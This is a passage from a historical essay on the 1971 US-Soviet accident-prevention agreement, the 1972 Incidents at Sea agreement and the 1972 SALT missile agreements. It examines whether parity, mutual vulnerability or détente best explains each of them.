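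It is hard to tell how seriously Moscow meant the proposal. Dobrynin told Kissinger that the delegation in Vienna had drafted the wording, that he had worried the Americans would read too much into it, and that the Soviet government would drop the clause if Washington objected. Yet by Kissinger's account, Dobrynin also indicated that an agreement on provocative attack was the major political point for Moscow, whatever its individual clauses. The aide-mémoire from Moscow mentioned only the accidental or unsanctioned use of nuclear weapons, not provocation or third countries. The Soviets may have been testing, in a form they could easily disown, American interest in siding with them against China. Or the delegation may have gone somewhat further than its government intended.

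In his first response, Kissinger distinguished the technical means of notification, which he thought would cause no undue problem, from the political consequences of cooperating against third countries, which he said would significantly change the international situation. Rather than refuse, he told Dobrynin that something so important belonged at a higher level than SALT, and he used it to press for a summit in 1970. Dobrynin replied that the American operation in Cambodia that spring and the approaching Soviet Party Congress made a summit difficult.

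To get around the problem, Kissinger offered on 20 July to explore a technical agreement limited to matters that concerned only the two countries, such as unauthorised missile launches or mass flights of bombers. He and Dobrynin would have to negotiate it themselves, because Smith had no authority to do it. Dobrynin promised to get back to him.

Washington had a strong reason to avoid the broader version, because an agreement that seemed to approve Soviet action against China could have wrecked the opening to Beijing. By the spring of 1971 Nixon and Kissinger were discussing how to tell the Chinese about progress in SALT and assure them that arms control was not aimed at China.

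The signed agreement follows the division Kissinger had suggested, although it does not mention bomber flights. Its preamble describes reducing the risk of nuclear war as "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country". If a weapon is involved in an accident, the country that owns it must try to make it harmless or destroy it. The agreement does not require either side to act against anyone else.

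The agreement still covered some incidents involving third countries. The duty to report unexplained nuclear incidents and unidentified objects on warning systems could apply to a Chinese missile or explosion. Each side would then have to inform the other even if it did not know who was responsible, but neither would be committed to joint action. A US–China channel for AI incidents could work the same way.

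The agreement also requires little openness. Each government improves its own safeguards "as it deems necessary", and does not have to describe them or let the other side inspect them. A secretive government could accept this much more easily than the inspectors and foreign observation posts that Washington had proposed in the early 1960s.

The hotline was even less contentious. The 1963 link ran by cable across several European countries, and accidents had cut the cable more than once. The United States arranged one new satellite circuit through the international Intelsat system, and the Soviet Union provided the other through its Molniya satellites. Each government could use both, so a failure in one system would not cut off communication. The equality of this arrangement was unrelated to how many missiles either side owned.

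### Why these agreements came before missile limits

The Soviet aide-mémoire of July 1970 shows that the two sides were closer to agreement on accidental war than on offensive missiles. The Soviet government did not expect to settle the differences over offensive missiles in the current session. It objected to a special ceiling on its heavy missiles and to a level for bombers that would favour the United States. It said that the two sides had found points in common on accidental war and could agree on specific questions without difficulty. Dobrynin told Kissinger that Moscow had instructed Semyonov to concentrate for a while on accidental and provocative attacks, to give the Americans time to develop their position on the other issues.

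The Soviet government was also ready to limit missile defences separately, but Washington was not. On 9 July Kissinger said that the president would not split up a SALT agreement, because limits on defences alone would leave American land-based missiles exposed while the Soviet force continued to grow. This refusal also affected the accident agreement. Kissinger was willing to discuss it, but on 20 July he told Dobrynin that Smith was under instructions "not to split off anything".

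In May 1971, the two governments announced that they would work on limits to missile defences together with some limits on offensive weapons. This gave Washington the link it wanted between the two, so it could sign an accident agreement without encouraging Moscow to ask for a separate agreement on defences as well. That is probably why the United States stopped objecting to a separate text, although the working groups also needed time to prepare the drafts. The accident agreement was nearly finished, while the missile agreements still required decisions on which weapons to freeze and for how long.

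Relations in 1970 were not good enough for détente alone to explain the progress on accidents. According to a CIA briefing for Nixon, about 10,000 Soviets, not counting diplomats, were in Egypt that June, including pilots and missile crews helping it against Israel. On 9 July, Dobrynin and Kissinger discussed accidental war. Later in the same meeting, Dobrynin asked whether the two countries were on a collision course in the Middle East, and Kissinger replied that he had reluctantly concluded they were. American troops had gone into Cambodia only weeks before, yet SALT continued through both crises.

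The Soviet government wrote in the aide-mémoire that the international situation was one of the most important conditions for successful arms talks. Kissinger pointed out to Dobrynin that Moscow was now accepting linkage, which it had strenuously rejected the year before. But neither government applied linkage strictly enough to break off the talks, as Washington had done in August 1968. A wish for better relations seems to have been enough to keep them negotiating about accidents while relations were poor. By September 1971 relations had improved, and the four powers had just signed an agreement on Berlin.

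### How much parity explains

The United States and the Soviet Union did not need equal numbers of weapons to reach the 1971 agreements. The Soviet Union still trailed in launchers and warheads when the delegations began discussing accidental war, and it had trailed by a much wider ratio when the two sides agreed on the original hotline. In the aide-mémoire, the Soviet government used the phrase "equal security" twice when discussing limits on offensive weapons but never when discussing accidents. The accident agreement does not mention equality.

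Mutual vulnerability probably mattered more, because a false alarm endangers both sides when each can devastate the other. But Kennedy had already thought in these terms in 1963, and McNamara had used them publicly in 1967. Mutual vulnerability can therefore explain why governments might want an accident agreement, but not why they signed one in 1971.

Parity in the sense of equal political standing better explains the timing. In the mid-1960s Moscow refused to discuss a freeze that would have locked in its inferiority, and it accepted talks once its force was catching up. SALT then gave diplomats and military experts a regular place to work on accidents, alongside a larger negotiation that both leaderships cared about. The Soviet build-up thus indirectly helped to produce the accident agreement, though the effect may not have been large. The two governments had negotiated the 1963 hotline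 without any such talks, and nothing in the accident agreement required a negotiation on missiles.

A rival explanation is that both governments wanted an early and politically easy success. The documents support this more clearly for Moscow than for Washington. In July 1970 Dobrynin suggested that the foreign ministers could sign a separate agreement on missile defence later that summer, perhaps at the United Nations, and he repeatedly offered to drop any wording on accidental war that offended Washington.

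Nixon cared about political credit. In 1971 he often recalled how much Kennedy had gained from the test ban treaty, although he and Kissinger thought it had little strategic importance. "We can use something like this at this time," he said of the public relations value of progress in SALT, but he was talking about the bargain on missiles. He feared that Secretary of State William Rogers and the SALT delegation would take the credit he wanted for himself. Rogers, not Nixon, signed the accident agreement with Gromyko, which suggests that Nixon did not regard it as the success he was waiting for.

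Washington did not accept the Soviet offer in the summer of 1970, so an early success was not its main aim. It kept the accident agreement tied to missile limits and used Moscow's interest in the subject to press for a summit. That choice probably delayed the agreement by some months, though the technical work would have taken some of that time anyway. Neither side had to give up a weapon or settle what counted as equal, which is still a good explanation of why the accident agreement came before the missile limits.

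## The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

American and Soviet ships were colliding at sea while the SALT delegations drafted rules for accidents that might lead to nuclear war. The two navies negotiated their own rules to prevent such collisions and signed them in Moscow on 25 May 1972. By then the Soviet navy was large enough to meet the American navy on every ocean, though it was still weaker in combat. The agreement therefore helps to show whether rivals need equal strength in the field they are regulating or only exposure to the same accidents.

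### Collisions and close passes

In the first fifteen years after the Second World War, most dangerous encounters happened in the air. American aircraft flew along the edge of Soviet territory, and sometimes over it, to gather intelligence. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) cites one count of more than 200 American airmen lost in such incidents. The Soviet navy mostly stayed near its own coasts until the mid-1960s, when it began to deploy around the world.

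Soviet ships then started following American carriers. They aimed weapons at American vessels, fired flares, shone searchlights at them and cut across their bows. American pilots flew low over Soviet ships in return. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy from 1970 to 1974, called it a "running game of chicken" and admitted that both sides played it. He had done so himself in 1962, when he commanded a ship against a Soviet frigate in the Baltic.

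The worst known case came in the Sea of Japan, where the American destroyer *Walker*, hunting submarines with a task force, collided with a Soviet destroyer on 10 May 1967. The next day a second Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker*. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted the government to consider letting the navy open fire in such cases. President Johnson chose diplomacy, and on 16 April 1968 his administration proposed talks on "safety on the sea". David Winkler, a historian and former naval officer, reconstructed these events in a paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996).

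The Soviet government did not take up the offer, even after a Soviet Tu-16 bomber making repeated close passes of the American carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea on 25 May 1968, killing its crew. Incidents became less frequent from late 1968 until the end of 1969, which Redden and Saunders attribute partly to American complaints, but they increased again in 1970. On 10 November 1970, two and a half years after the American proposal, a Soviet foreign ministry official told the US embassy that his government was ready to talk.

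### The two navies around 1970

By some measures, the Soviet fleet was larger than the American one. It had the most submarines in the world, and 25 cruisers to the Americans' nine (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). In April and May 1970, nearly 200 Soviet vessels took part in Okean, an exercise in the Atlantic, the Mediterranean, the Barents Sea and the western Pacific.

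The same exercise showed that the fleet was weakest in the air. The Soviet Union had no aircraft carriers apart from anti-submarine cruisers that carried helicopters. Its larger ships had long-range missiles but seemed to depend on land-based aircraft to find targets for them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Soviet Naval Activities 1970* (1971), a survey of Soviet military publications from 1970, concluded that the missiles' effective range would be much shorter without command of the air.

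Western officials disagreed about the naval balance. Denis Healey, the British defence minister, boasted in 1969 that in a general war Soviet warships would be sunk within minutes. While asking a Senate committee for money in March 1971, Zumwalt said that the US Navy would lose a conventional war against the Soviet one. A journalist later accused the navy's leaders of having known that the Soviet fleet was a "paper tiger". The editor of *Jane's Fighting Ships*, a British reference annual, warned of a Soviet "super navy". The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Pentagon Denies Soviets Have Naval Edge in Mediterranean* reported a Pentagon spokesman's reply that American carriers and missile submarines kept the United States ahead there.

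Later writers disagree about how closely the Soviet navy matched the American one. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, describes the two as on a par despite the Soviet disadvantage in carriers and technology. Redden and Saunders see a "relative balance". Winkler thinks the naval balance still heavily favoured the West. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Steve Kime, a former American naval attaché in Moscow, told Winkler that the Soviet navy was credible as a nuclear threat and as a presence in distant waters, but not as a force for conventional war. On that view, the Soviet navy had roughly matched the American one in reach but not in strength. Reach matters more for collisions, because a weaker navy's ships can still ram a stronger navy's.

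### What each side wanted

The American navy wanted Soviet ships to stop interfering with its carriers and supply ships. A carrier launching or recovering aircraft has to hold a steady course, and a ship that cuts across its path endangers both vessels and the aircrews. The *Walker* was trying to keep Soviet warships away from a carrier's flight operations when the first collision happened.

Soviet motives are harder to establish, and Winkler's paper considers several. The night before Moscow accepted, a Soviet destroyer collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal*, killing Soviet sailors, but Winkler doubts that any bureaucracy could have reacted so fast. The Soviets had also just agreed to release two American generals whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia, and may have wanted to repair relations. Winkler thinks this affair gave Moscow a convenient moment to accept but was not the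 reason it did.

A senior Soviet captain suggested a more practical motive at a reception in Leningrad in October 1971. He told an American delegate, Captain Robert Congdon, that the Soviet navy had grown so quickly that it had put officers in their early thirties in command of its new missile ships. He feared that some of them lacked the maturity and skill to handle a ship close to the Americans. Congdon recalled the conversation two decades later, so the wording is not reliable, but the worry is plausible in a fleet that had recently moved from coastal patrols to the open ocean.

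The Soviet merchant fleet also needed protection. Its capacity had risen from two million tons in 1945 to more than thirteen million by the start of the 1970s. The Soviet navy could not guard these ships everywhere, and its commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, complained that American warplanes shadowed them to intimidate their crews. Kissinger later wrote that, after North Vietnam's offensive in the spring of 1972, the Nixon administration considered harassing Soviet merchant ships on their way to Cuba.

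Finally, the Soviet navy wanted recognition. It ranked low within the Soviet armed forces, and no other branch had a formal relationship with its American counterpart. Kime suggested that the Soviets had harassed American ships partly to win respect, and that an agreement would win it more safely, because the US Navy would have to treat them as equals "even though in reality they were not". This is an American interpretation, but later Soviet conduct gave it some support. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) quotes Captain Edward Melanson, who attended several later review meetings. He thought the Americans saw a technical agreement, while the Soviet navy valued it politically because it set the navy apart from the other services.

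If so, the Soviet navy gained equal standing from the agreement and did not need it beforehand. The American side could grant it with little sacrifice, since meeting with Soviet admirals did not require the US Navy to give up any ships.

### Two rounds of talks

The White House considered intelligence as well as safety when it prepared for the talks. In February 1971 it ordered a study of the American options, with particular attention to "military and intelligence factors" (National Security Council, *National Security Study Memorandum 119*, 1971). Naval officers did most of the negotiating. The first round took place in Moscow in October 1971, around the time the two governments announced Nixon's visit. John Warner, the under secretary of the navy, led the American delegation. The Soviet navy met the delegation with a motorcade of limousines and promised that this would be a navy-run affair.

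The two delegations initialled a provisional text that met all the main American objectives, partly because the Soviets agreed to leave their own main concern, encounters between aircraft, for a later round. Warner's instructions did not allow him to discuss such encounters. According to *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, a 1971 memo by the White House aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Warner reported that Moscow would withhold final approval until it got some satisfaction on the subject. Sonnenfeldt favoured going ahead, provided the American position protected "our operational and intelligence interests".

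Kissinger (1971) then used *National Security Study Memorandum 140* to order a second study, on American aircraft flying near Soviet aircraft and ships. The final text requires aircraft commanders to be cautious when approaching the other side's aircraft as well as its ships, and bans simulated attacks on both, so the Soviets seem to have obtained at least part of what they asked for. The second round opened in Washington on 17 May 1972. Eight days later Warner, by then secretary of the navy, signed the agreement with Gorshkov during Nixon's summit with Brezhnev.

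### What the rules cover

Ships must stay well clear of each other and keep out of the way of a vessel that is launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship may follow another to watch it, but must not endanger or "embarrass" it, which in naval usage means hampering its movements. Neither side may simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. As a rule, each government gives three to five days' notice of planned actions on the high seas that might endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and the navies meet every year to review what has happened.

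These rules are the same for both sides, but the two fleets benefited from different ones. The ban on obstructing flight operations helped the United States more, because it had the carriers. The limits on low passes by aircraft helped the Soviet Union more, because American carrier planes often flew over its ships, which had no fighters of their own to send up. In May 1973 a protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships, which also helped the Soviet Union because it was worried about its merchant fleet. The bargain did not require similar navies, and the differences between them gave each side something to trade.

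The main unresolved issue in the talks was the Soviet demand for fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, partly because they feared setting a precedent for the international negotiations then under way on the law of the sea. Naval intelligence also argued that the Soviets could inspect American warships when they were open to the public during hundreds of foreign port visits, whereas Americans had few ways to see a Soviet ship except by going close to it at sea. The navy therefore believed that a uniform distance would put the United States at a disadvantage. The Soviets signed the agreement without the provision and raised it again at later reviews. Some of the Americans involved came to think that the proposal had been a sincere attempt to improve safety.

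The agreement has very little on submarines. Ships exercising with a submerged submarine must show the appropriate signals, but the agreement does not limit the number of submarines or where they patrol. It also does not apply in territorial waters. This mattered in early 1988, when Soviet vessels rammed two American warships asserting a right of passage off Crimea.

### Did incidents become rarer?

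Almost everyone who has studied the agreement says that incidents became less frequent. Winkler found that they fell substantially in the first decade. According to FAS, the American navy secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The only annual figures are in Pedrozo's article, which reports a fall from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo took them from an article by a retired admiral, and it is unclear what counted as an incident.

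Another count is hard to reconcile with that one. Winkler's later book lists more than 300 reportable incidents involving the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies since 1972, according to *Book Review Incidents at Sea American Confrontations* (Bogart, 2018). The book runs to 2016, so this comes to about seven a year. Either incidents kept falling steeply after 1974, or the two lists use different thresholds. It is fairly certain that incidents fell, but not by how much.

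It is also uncertain how much of the fall was due to the agreement. Incidents had declined in 1968 and 1969 without one, and relations were already improving by 1972. But Lehman made his remark after several years of poor relations, so détente cannot account for it. In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, about 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposite sides, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them.

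The best evidence for the agreement comes from cases in which one side stopped a particular practice soon after the other complained about it, which general goodwill would not explain. Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected, according to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). Later in 1983, the Soviet navy interfered with American ships searching for the wreck of a Korean airliner that Soviet forces had shot down, and it stopped after the US Navy protested under the agreement.

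Compliance was far from perfect. In April 1980 the United States alleged six Soviet violations in eight days against a single American ship observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The record also comes almost entirely from one side. McKinney (2019) points out in a review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* that the book uses virtually no Russian sources, so it cannot show whether Soviet officers usually blamed the Americans.

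### Equal strength or equal exposure

Exposure to accidents explains the agreement better than equal strength does. The United States proposed the talks in 1968, when it was ahead both at sea and in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed while it still had no carriers to match the American ones. Eleven other NATO members later made similar agreements with Moscow, including Portugal, Greece and Norway, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. None of these three had a navy nearly as strong as the Soviet one. They had the US Navy's support and an existing text to copy, so their agreements are weaker evidence than the US–Soviet one, but they still count against the idea that only equals can sign.

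Redden and Saunders reach a similar view by examining surveillance. By the early 1970s, Soviet intelligence ships and aircraft were operating off both American coasts, much as American ones did around the Soviet Union. Each side could harass the other's ships and aircraft but could also lose its own. Redden and Saunders call this "mutual vulnerability", here meaning the vulnerability of ships and aircraft on patrol, and consider it one of three causes of the agreement. The other two were détente and the fear that a collision might escalate. They think this fear was probably the most important cause.

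Pedrozo makes the best case that Soviet naval strength explains the agreement. He argues against a similar agreement with China because the Soviet navy had earned equal treatment by becoming a global force, and China's had not. Strength and exposure to incidents are connected, since a country needs a sizeable fleet before its ships regularly meet a rival's far from home. But the Soviet build-up had already created that exposure by 1967, when Soviet destroyers were hitting the *Walker* and the Soviet fleet was still much weaker than the American one in the air.

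That date is also a problem for the exposure explanation. Both navies were at risk in April 1968, yet Moscow did not take up the American proposal until November 1970. The Okean exercise and the growing number of inexperienced captains may have made the danger more obvious in the meantime. But SALT had also begun, and the Soviet leadership now wanted better relations with Washington. Exposure gave both navies a reason to want rules, but détente probably better explains when they agreed on them.

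## The 1972 missile agreements

Unlike the accident agreement and the rules for ships, missile limits put numbers on each side's forces, so the two governments had to settle which of them was stronger. On 26 May 1972, the day after the navies signed in Moscow, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which set equal limits on missile defences, and the Interim Agreement, which let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States. American officials accepted the inequality partly because the United States was well ahead in warheads. Since each side led on a different measure, it is unclear in what sense the agreements rested on parity.

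### What the two agreements allowed

Each country could have one missile-defence site around its capital and another around a field of missile silos, under terms that the Department of State (1972) explained to Nixon in a letter of 10 June. Each site could cover a circle with a radius of 150 kilometres and hold 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, and the centres of the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. The treaty also limited radars, because a network of powerful ones could become the base for a nationwide defence. Each side could have two large radars and eighteen smaller ones at its silo site, according to the treaty text in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. The treaty banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

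These limits were the same for both countries but affected different programmes. The Soviet Union already had a system around Moscow and had not started one to protect silos. The United States was building a site to protect silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and had to give up another it had begun at Malmstrom, Montana. It had not started one for Washington. Neither country built its second permitted site. In 1974 they reduced the allowance to one site each, and in 1976 the United States deactivated Grand Forks, as FAS records.

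The Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting new silos for five years. The United States had 1,054 silos, and the Soviet Union had about 1,618, an American estimate that included silos still under construction. The baseline for submarine launchers was 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union. The United States could go up to 710 and the Soviet Union up to 950, but only by dismantling an equal number of older launchers. Each side's total of silos and submarine launchers would therefore stay at about 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, whatever mix it chose.

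The agreement restricted heavy missiles such as the Soviet SS-9, which could carry a much larger payload than any American missile of the time. Neither side could convert a silo for light missiles into one for modern heavy missiles, or enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 per cent. Otherwise both could replace old missiles with better ones. The Department of State told Nixon that the agreement did not prohibit the two new American missiles with MIRVs, Minuteman III on land and Poseidon at sea.

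### What they left out

The agreements did not limit bombers, warheads, missile accuracy or the American aircraft in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office and available as a copy on a private website, explains why bombers were left out. Moscow wanted to count every American aircraft able to deliver a nuclear weapon on Soviet territory, but not its own medium-range missiles, which could hit Western Europe. Washington replied that its aircraft in Europe were there to defend allies. The two sides could not agree on a fair count, so they left aircraft out of the agreements.

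The notes list about 450 American B-52 bombers and about 190 Soviet heavy bombers. In June 1972, Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, sent warhead figures to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. Haig put the totals at about 5,900 on the permitted American missiles and 3,700 on the Soviet ones (Kieninger, 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). Both figures are higher than the number of missile warheads that either country had in 1972, so Haig was probably counting what the missiles would carry once current programmes were complete.

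| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers (frozen) | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers (starting figure) | 656 | 740 |
| All missile launchers | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Heavy bombers (no limit) | about 450 | about 190 |
| Warheads on permitted missiles (no limit) | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |

The Soviet Union had 38 per cent more missile launchers than the United States, or about 18 per cent more launchers and bombers combined. The United States had about 60 per cent more missile warheads, not counting the weapons on its bombers. About 280 of those bombers were to carry up to 20 short-range missiles each. A Soviet negotiator could present the extra launchers as compensation for American warheads, bombers and European bases, while an American critic could cite them as proof of Soviet superiority.

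Kissinger's office prepared for that criticism. In its notes, it predicted opponents would say that the agreement ratified "not parity but Soviet superiority", since Moscow could catch up in MIRVs while Washington could not catch up in missiles. It suggested answering that the United States was already superior in "the most important characteristics", such as warheads. Neither the critics nor the officials replying to them described the two forces as equal.

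Launchers were also easier to count than warheads. Each side checked compliance with its own satellites and other instruments, and promised not to interfere with the other's. A satellite could photograph a silo but could not show how many warheads the missile inside carried. Counting warheads would have required inspectors, whom the Soviet government would not admit. This method of verification therefore favoured a limit on launchers, of which the United States had fewer.

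### What each side gave up

The Soviet government's main aim was to stop American missile defence. A nationwide version of the American Safeguard system might have weakened Soviet retaliation after an American first strike. The Soviet Union's own system was modest. In an August 1970 paper, held in the National Security Archive's collection on the ABM Treaty, CIA analysts wrote that the Soviet government had cut back its plans for defending Moscow and had probably recognised that an attacker could saturate the system or exhaust its interceptors.

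Washington's main aim was to stop the Soviet build-up. Kissinger's office estimated that the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have more than 1,000 submarine launchers within five years. The United States was putting MIRVs on existing missiles but was not adding launchers, and even with maximum effort its next submarine would not be ready before 1978. A freeze would therefore interrupt Soviet construction without stopping any American offensive weapons programme. In its notes, the office advised defenders of the agreement to compare it with having no agreement, since an ideal one was not available.

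Both governments gave up something of uncertain value. Kissinger's office admitted that Congress would not pay for the full Safeguard system "under any circumstances", and that even a four-site version had attracted support mainly as a bargaining chip. Kissinger privately acknowledged that he had "no military rationale" for the sites protecting silos. According to the notes, Moscow might never have intended to build more land-based missiles than the freeze allowed. The Americans may have traded a defence they could not build for a halt in Soviet missile building that would partly have happened anyway, although the limit on submarines probably did restrain the Soviet Union.

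The administration's early proposals had asked for more. In April 1970 its delegation offered to freeze missile launchers at the American level of 1,710 and then cut 100 a year for seven years. Moscow rejected the proposal, which would have required it to scrap missiles it had just built and did not cover American aircraft in Europe. In the same round the Americans proposed restricting missile defence to the two capitals, and the Soviet delegation quickly agreed. The National Security Archive suggests that Nixon and Kissinger had probably expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped them get money for Safeguard from Congress.

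Soviet acceptance of missile defences limited to capitals was awkward for the White House because the United States was building its defences around silos in the northern plains. In August 1970 the Americans offered a choice between defending capitals and having no defences, and the Soviets again chose capitals. In January 1971 Kissinger privately proposed that Moscow keep its system while the United States built three sites to protect silos. The final treaty treated the two countries equally, allowing each one site around its capital and one around silos, although neither intended to use both rights.

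### The private channel and the May 1971 compromise

Much of this bargaining bypassed the official delegations. Kissinger had been meeting Dobrynin in private since February 1969, and Nixon kept the talks secret from Secretary of State Rogers, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and Gerard Smith, who led the SALT delegation. In December 1970 Moscow formally proposed an agreement on missile defences alone. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy and offered to accept this if the Soviet Union began no new missile silos while the two sides negotiated limits on offensive weapons.

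Progress from there was slow, according to Garrity and Mahan. Dobrynin confirmed agreement in principle in February, but then spent much of the next two months in Moscow while the Soviet leaders prepared for and held a Party Congress. He returned in late April with a clearer acceptance. He and Kissinger spent part of May arguing about the word "simultaneously". Kissinger wanted a letter from Kosygin to say that the two agreements would be concluded at the same time, because otherwise Moscow could obtain limits on defences and go on building missiles. Dobrynin said it would be hard to assemble the Soviet leaders to approve the change, so Kissinger settled for recording the American understanding in his own memoranda.

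On 20 May both governments announced that they would concentrate that year on an agreement to limit missile defences, and would accept "certain measures" on offensive weapons alongside it. The United States had dropped its demand for a comprehensive agreement, and the Soviet Union its demand for one on defences alone. The wording left open which offensive weapons the freeze would cover. Laird apparently noticed that the private letters spoke of a "treaty" on defences but only an "agreement" on offensive weapons, which seemed to favour Moscow. The final terms kept this difference, with a permanent ABM Treaty and a five-year missile freeze.

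American negotiators tried to compensate for this difference. On 9 May 1972 Smith's delegation formally stated that if the two countries did not achieve more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years, the United States might have grounds to withdraw from the ABM Treaty.

The secrecy caused problems. Smith, who was conducting the official talks, learned of the compromise the day before it was announced. Soviet diplomats could raise in Vienna what Kissinger had already refused in private, and within days of the announcement their delegation again proposed settling missile defences first. The private channel ended a deadlock that had lasted months, but the delegations still had to negotiate the treaty article by article.

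Nixon and Kissinger also used linkage, which tied arms talks to progress in other areas. Nixon set this condition for starting the talks at his first private meeting with Dobrynin, in February 1969, and Dobrynin answered that he saw no direct connection. Washington never got the help over Vietnam that it wanted in return, and Moscow had limited influence on North Vietnam anyway. Berlin gave the Americans more leverage, because Moscow wanted an agreement there. In May 1971, when the Soviet delegation again put defences first, Kissinger told Nixon he had instructed the American ambassador to drag out the Berlin talks.

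By the spring of 1972, linkage threatened the Americans' own plans. North Vietnam had begun a major offensive, and Nixon repeatedly considered giving up the summit and both agreements to avoid humiliation in Vietnam. On 6 May he told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about SALT. Kissinger, who had visited Moscow in late April, did not believe that the Soviet leaders were directly colluding with Hanoi. He reported that they seemed embarrassed and that their aims for the summit went far beyond Vietnam.

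The summit opened on schedule. In August 1968 the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia had stopped missile talks before they began, yet in May 1972 the two leaders signed while the United States was at war with North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming. Both the nuclear balance and the leaders' political stake in an agreement had changed since 1968. Nixon needed a success before the November election. Détente, in the sense of a policy both leaders had committed themselves to, protected the agreements from a crisis that could have ended them.

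### The missed ban on MIRVs

The biggest omission was a limit on MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target. If each missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for every silo it destroys, so attacking gains little. A missile with several accurate warheads can destroy several silos, each holding a missile with several warheads of its own. Whichever side fires first then has a large advantage, which gives both sides a reason to strike quickly in a crisis.

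Smith proposed in 1969 that both countries "stop where we are", with a freeze on launchers and a ban on MIRVs and missile defences. The United States had begun testing MIRVs the year before and the Soviet Union had not. Officials believed that satellites and radar could detect flight tests, so a ban on testing might work without inspectors. But once a country had finished its tests, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or several. Smith also warned that without a ban, the Soviet Union would benefit later. His agency predicted that each Soviet SS-9 could carry up to eight warheads by 1978, so 400 of them could aim 3,200 warheads at American silos.

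Nixon did not let Smith present the plan in the negotiations. In April 1970 the Americans did offer a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but not on producing them, and insisted on inspections. The Soviets countered with a ban on production and deployment, but not on testing, and without inspections. Each proposal favored the country that made it. The United States could have kept producing a weapon it had largely tested under its own proposal, while the Soviet Union could not have developed one. The Soviet proposal would have let Moscow catch up in testing, and nobody could have verified that American production had stopped.

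Kieninger argues that Kissinger designed the American offer to satisfy Congress and be rejected by the Soviets. But Kissinger's office said in 1972 that it had tried to limit MIRVs and the Soviets had refused. The evidence favours Kieninger, since Nixon had privately called MIRVs the one issue on which "we really want to hold the line". John McCloy, who chaired the president's outside advisers on arms control, complained to Nixon in June 1970 that the demand for inspections made the proposal look unreasonable. Still, nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a better offer. A ban on testing would have left the Soviets permanently behind in a technology the United States had already flight-tested, and they had refused a freeze on launchers in the 1960s for a similar reason.

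The American lead lasted only briefly. Kissinger assured senators in June 1972 that the United States would keep its advantage in warheads throughout the five years, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. In May 1973 he proposed that Moscow stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, although the United States already had them, and Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger later said privately that the American position was so cynical he was embarrassed to present it. Soviet tests began that summer, and deployment followed in 1974.

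### Did Washington accept parity?

For a long time most scholars saw the agreements as cooperation to preserve mutual vulnerability. In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron traces this view to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. Schelling and Halperin argued that rivals could make war less likely by limiting weapons useful for a surprise attack and protecting the forces they would need to retaliate. Missile defence was dangerous on this theory because a country that struck first could use it to stop the few missiles its victim had left.

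The ABM Treaty is the best evidence for this older interpretation, because both governments gave up the possibility of protecting their populations from each other. What officials told Congress also supports it. Kissinger told senators that each side's ability to destroy the other had produced "a sort of interdependence for survival", and that more weapons no longer brought more usable political strength. The U.S. Department of Defense history similarly traces the talks to parity in the ability to retaliate.

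The treatment of MIRVs is hard to reconcile with the aim of reducing the incentive to strike first, because a government with that aim would have wanted to restrict them above almost everything else. Schelling himself complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" after 1972 because negotiators argued about numbers and ignored the technology that made a first strike more feasible.

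More recent historians think the neglect was intentional. According to Cameron, Brendan Green, John Maurer, and Niccolò Petrelli with Giordana Pulcini argue that Washington used SALT to limit the size of Soviet forces while leaving American technology unrestricted. Maurer stresses that the Nixon administration continued work on the Trident submarine missile, the B-1 bomber and a new land-based missile alongside the agreements. Laird insisted that such improvements were essential. Maurer argues that this combination capped Soviet forces, calmed domestic opposition to the arms race and moved the competition into technology, where the United States was strong. Petrelli and Pulcini likewise describe American planning and weapons development from 1969 to 1976 as a search for a qualitative edge.

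Green and Austin Long found that some American officials considered using the new weapons to limit damage in a nuclear war. Officials also believed that the nuclear balance would influence the political choices of allies, neutral countries and the Soviet Union, whether or not it would affect the outcome of a war. These findings address the objection that an edge is useless if both countries would be destroyed anyway.

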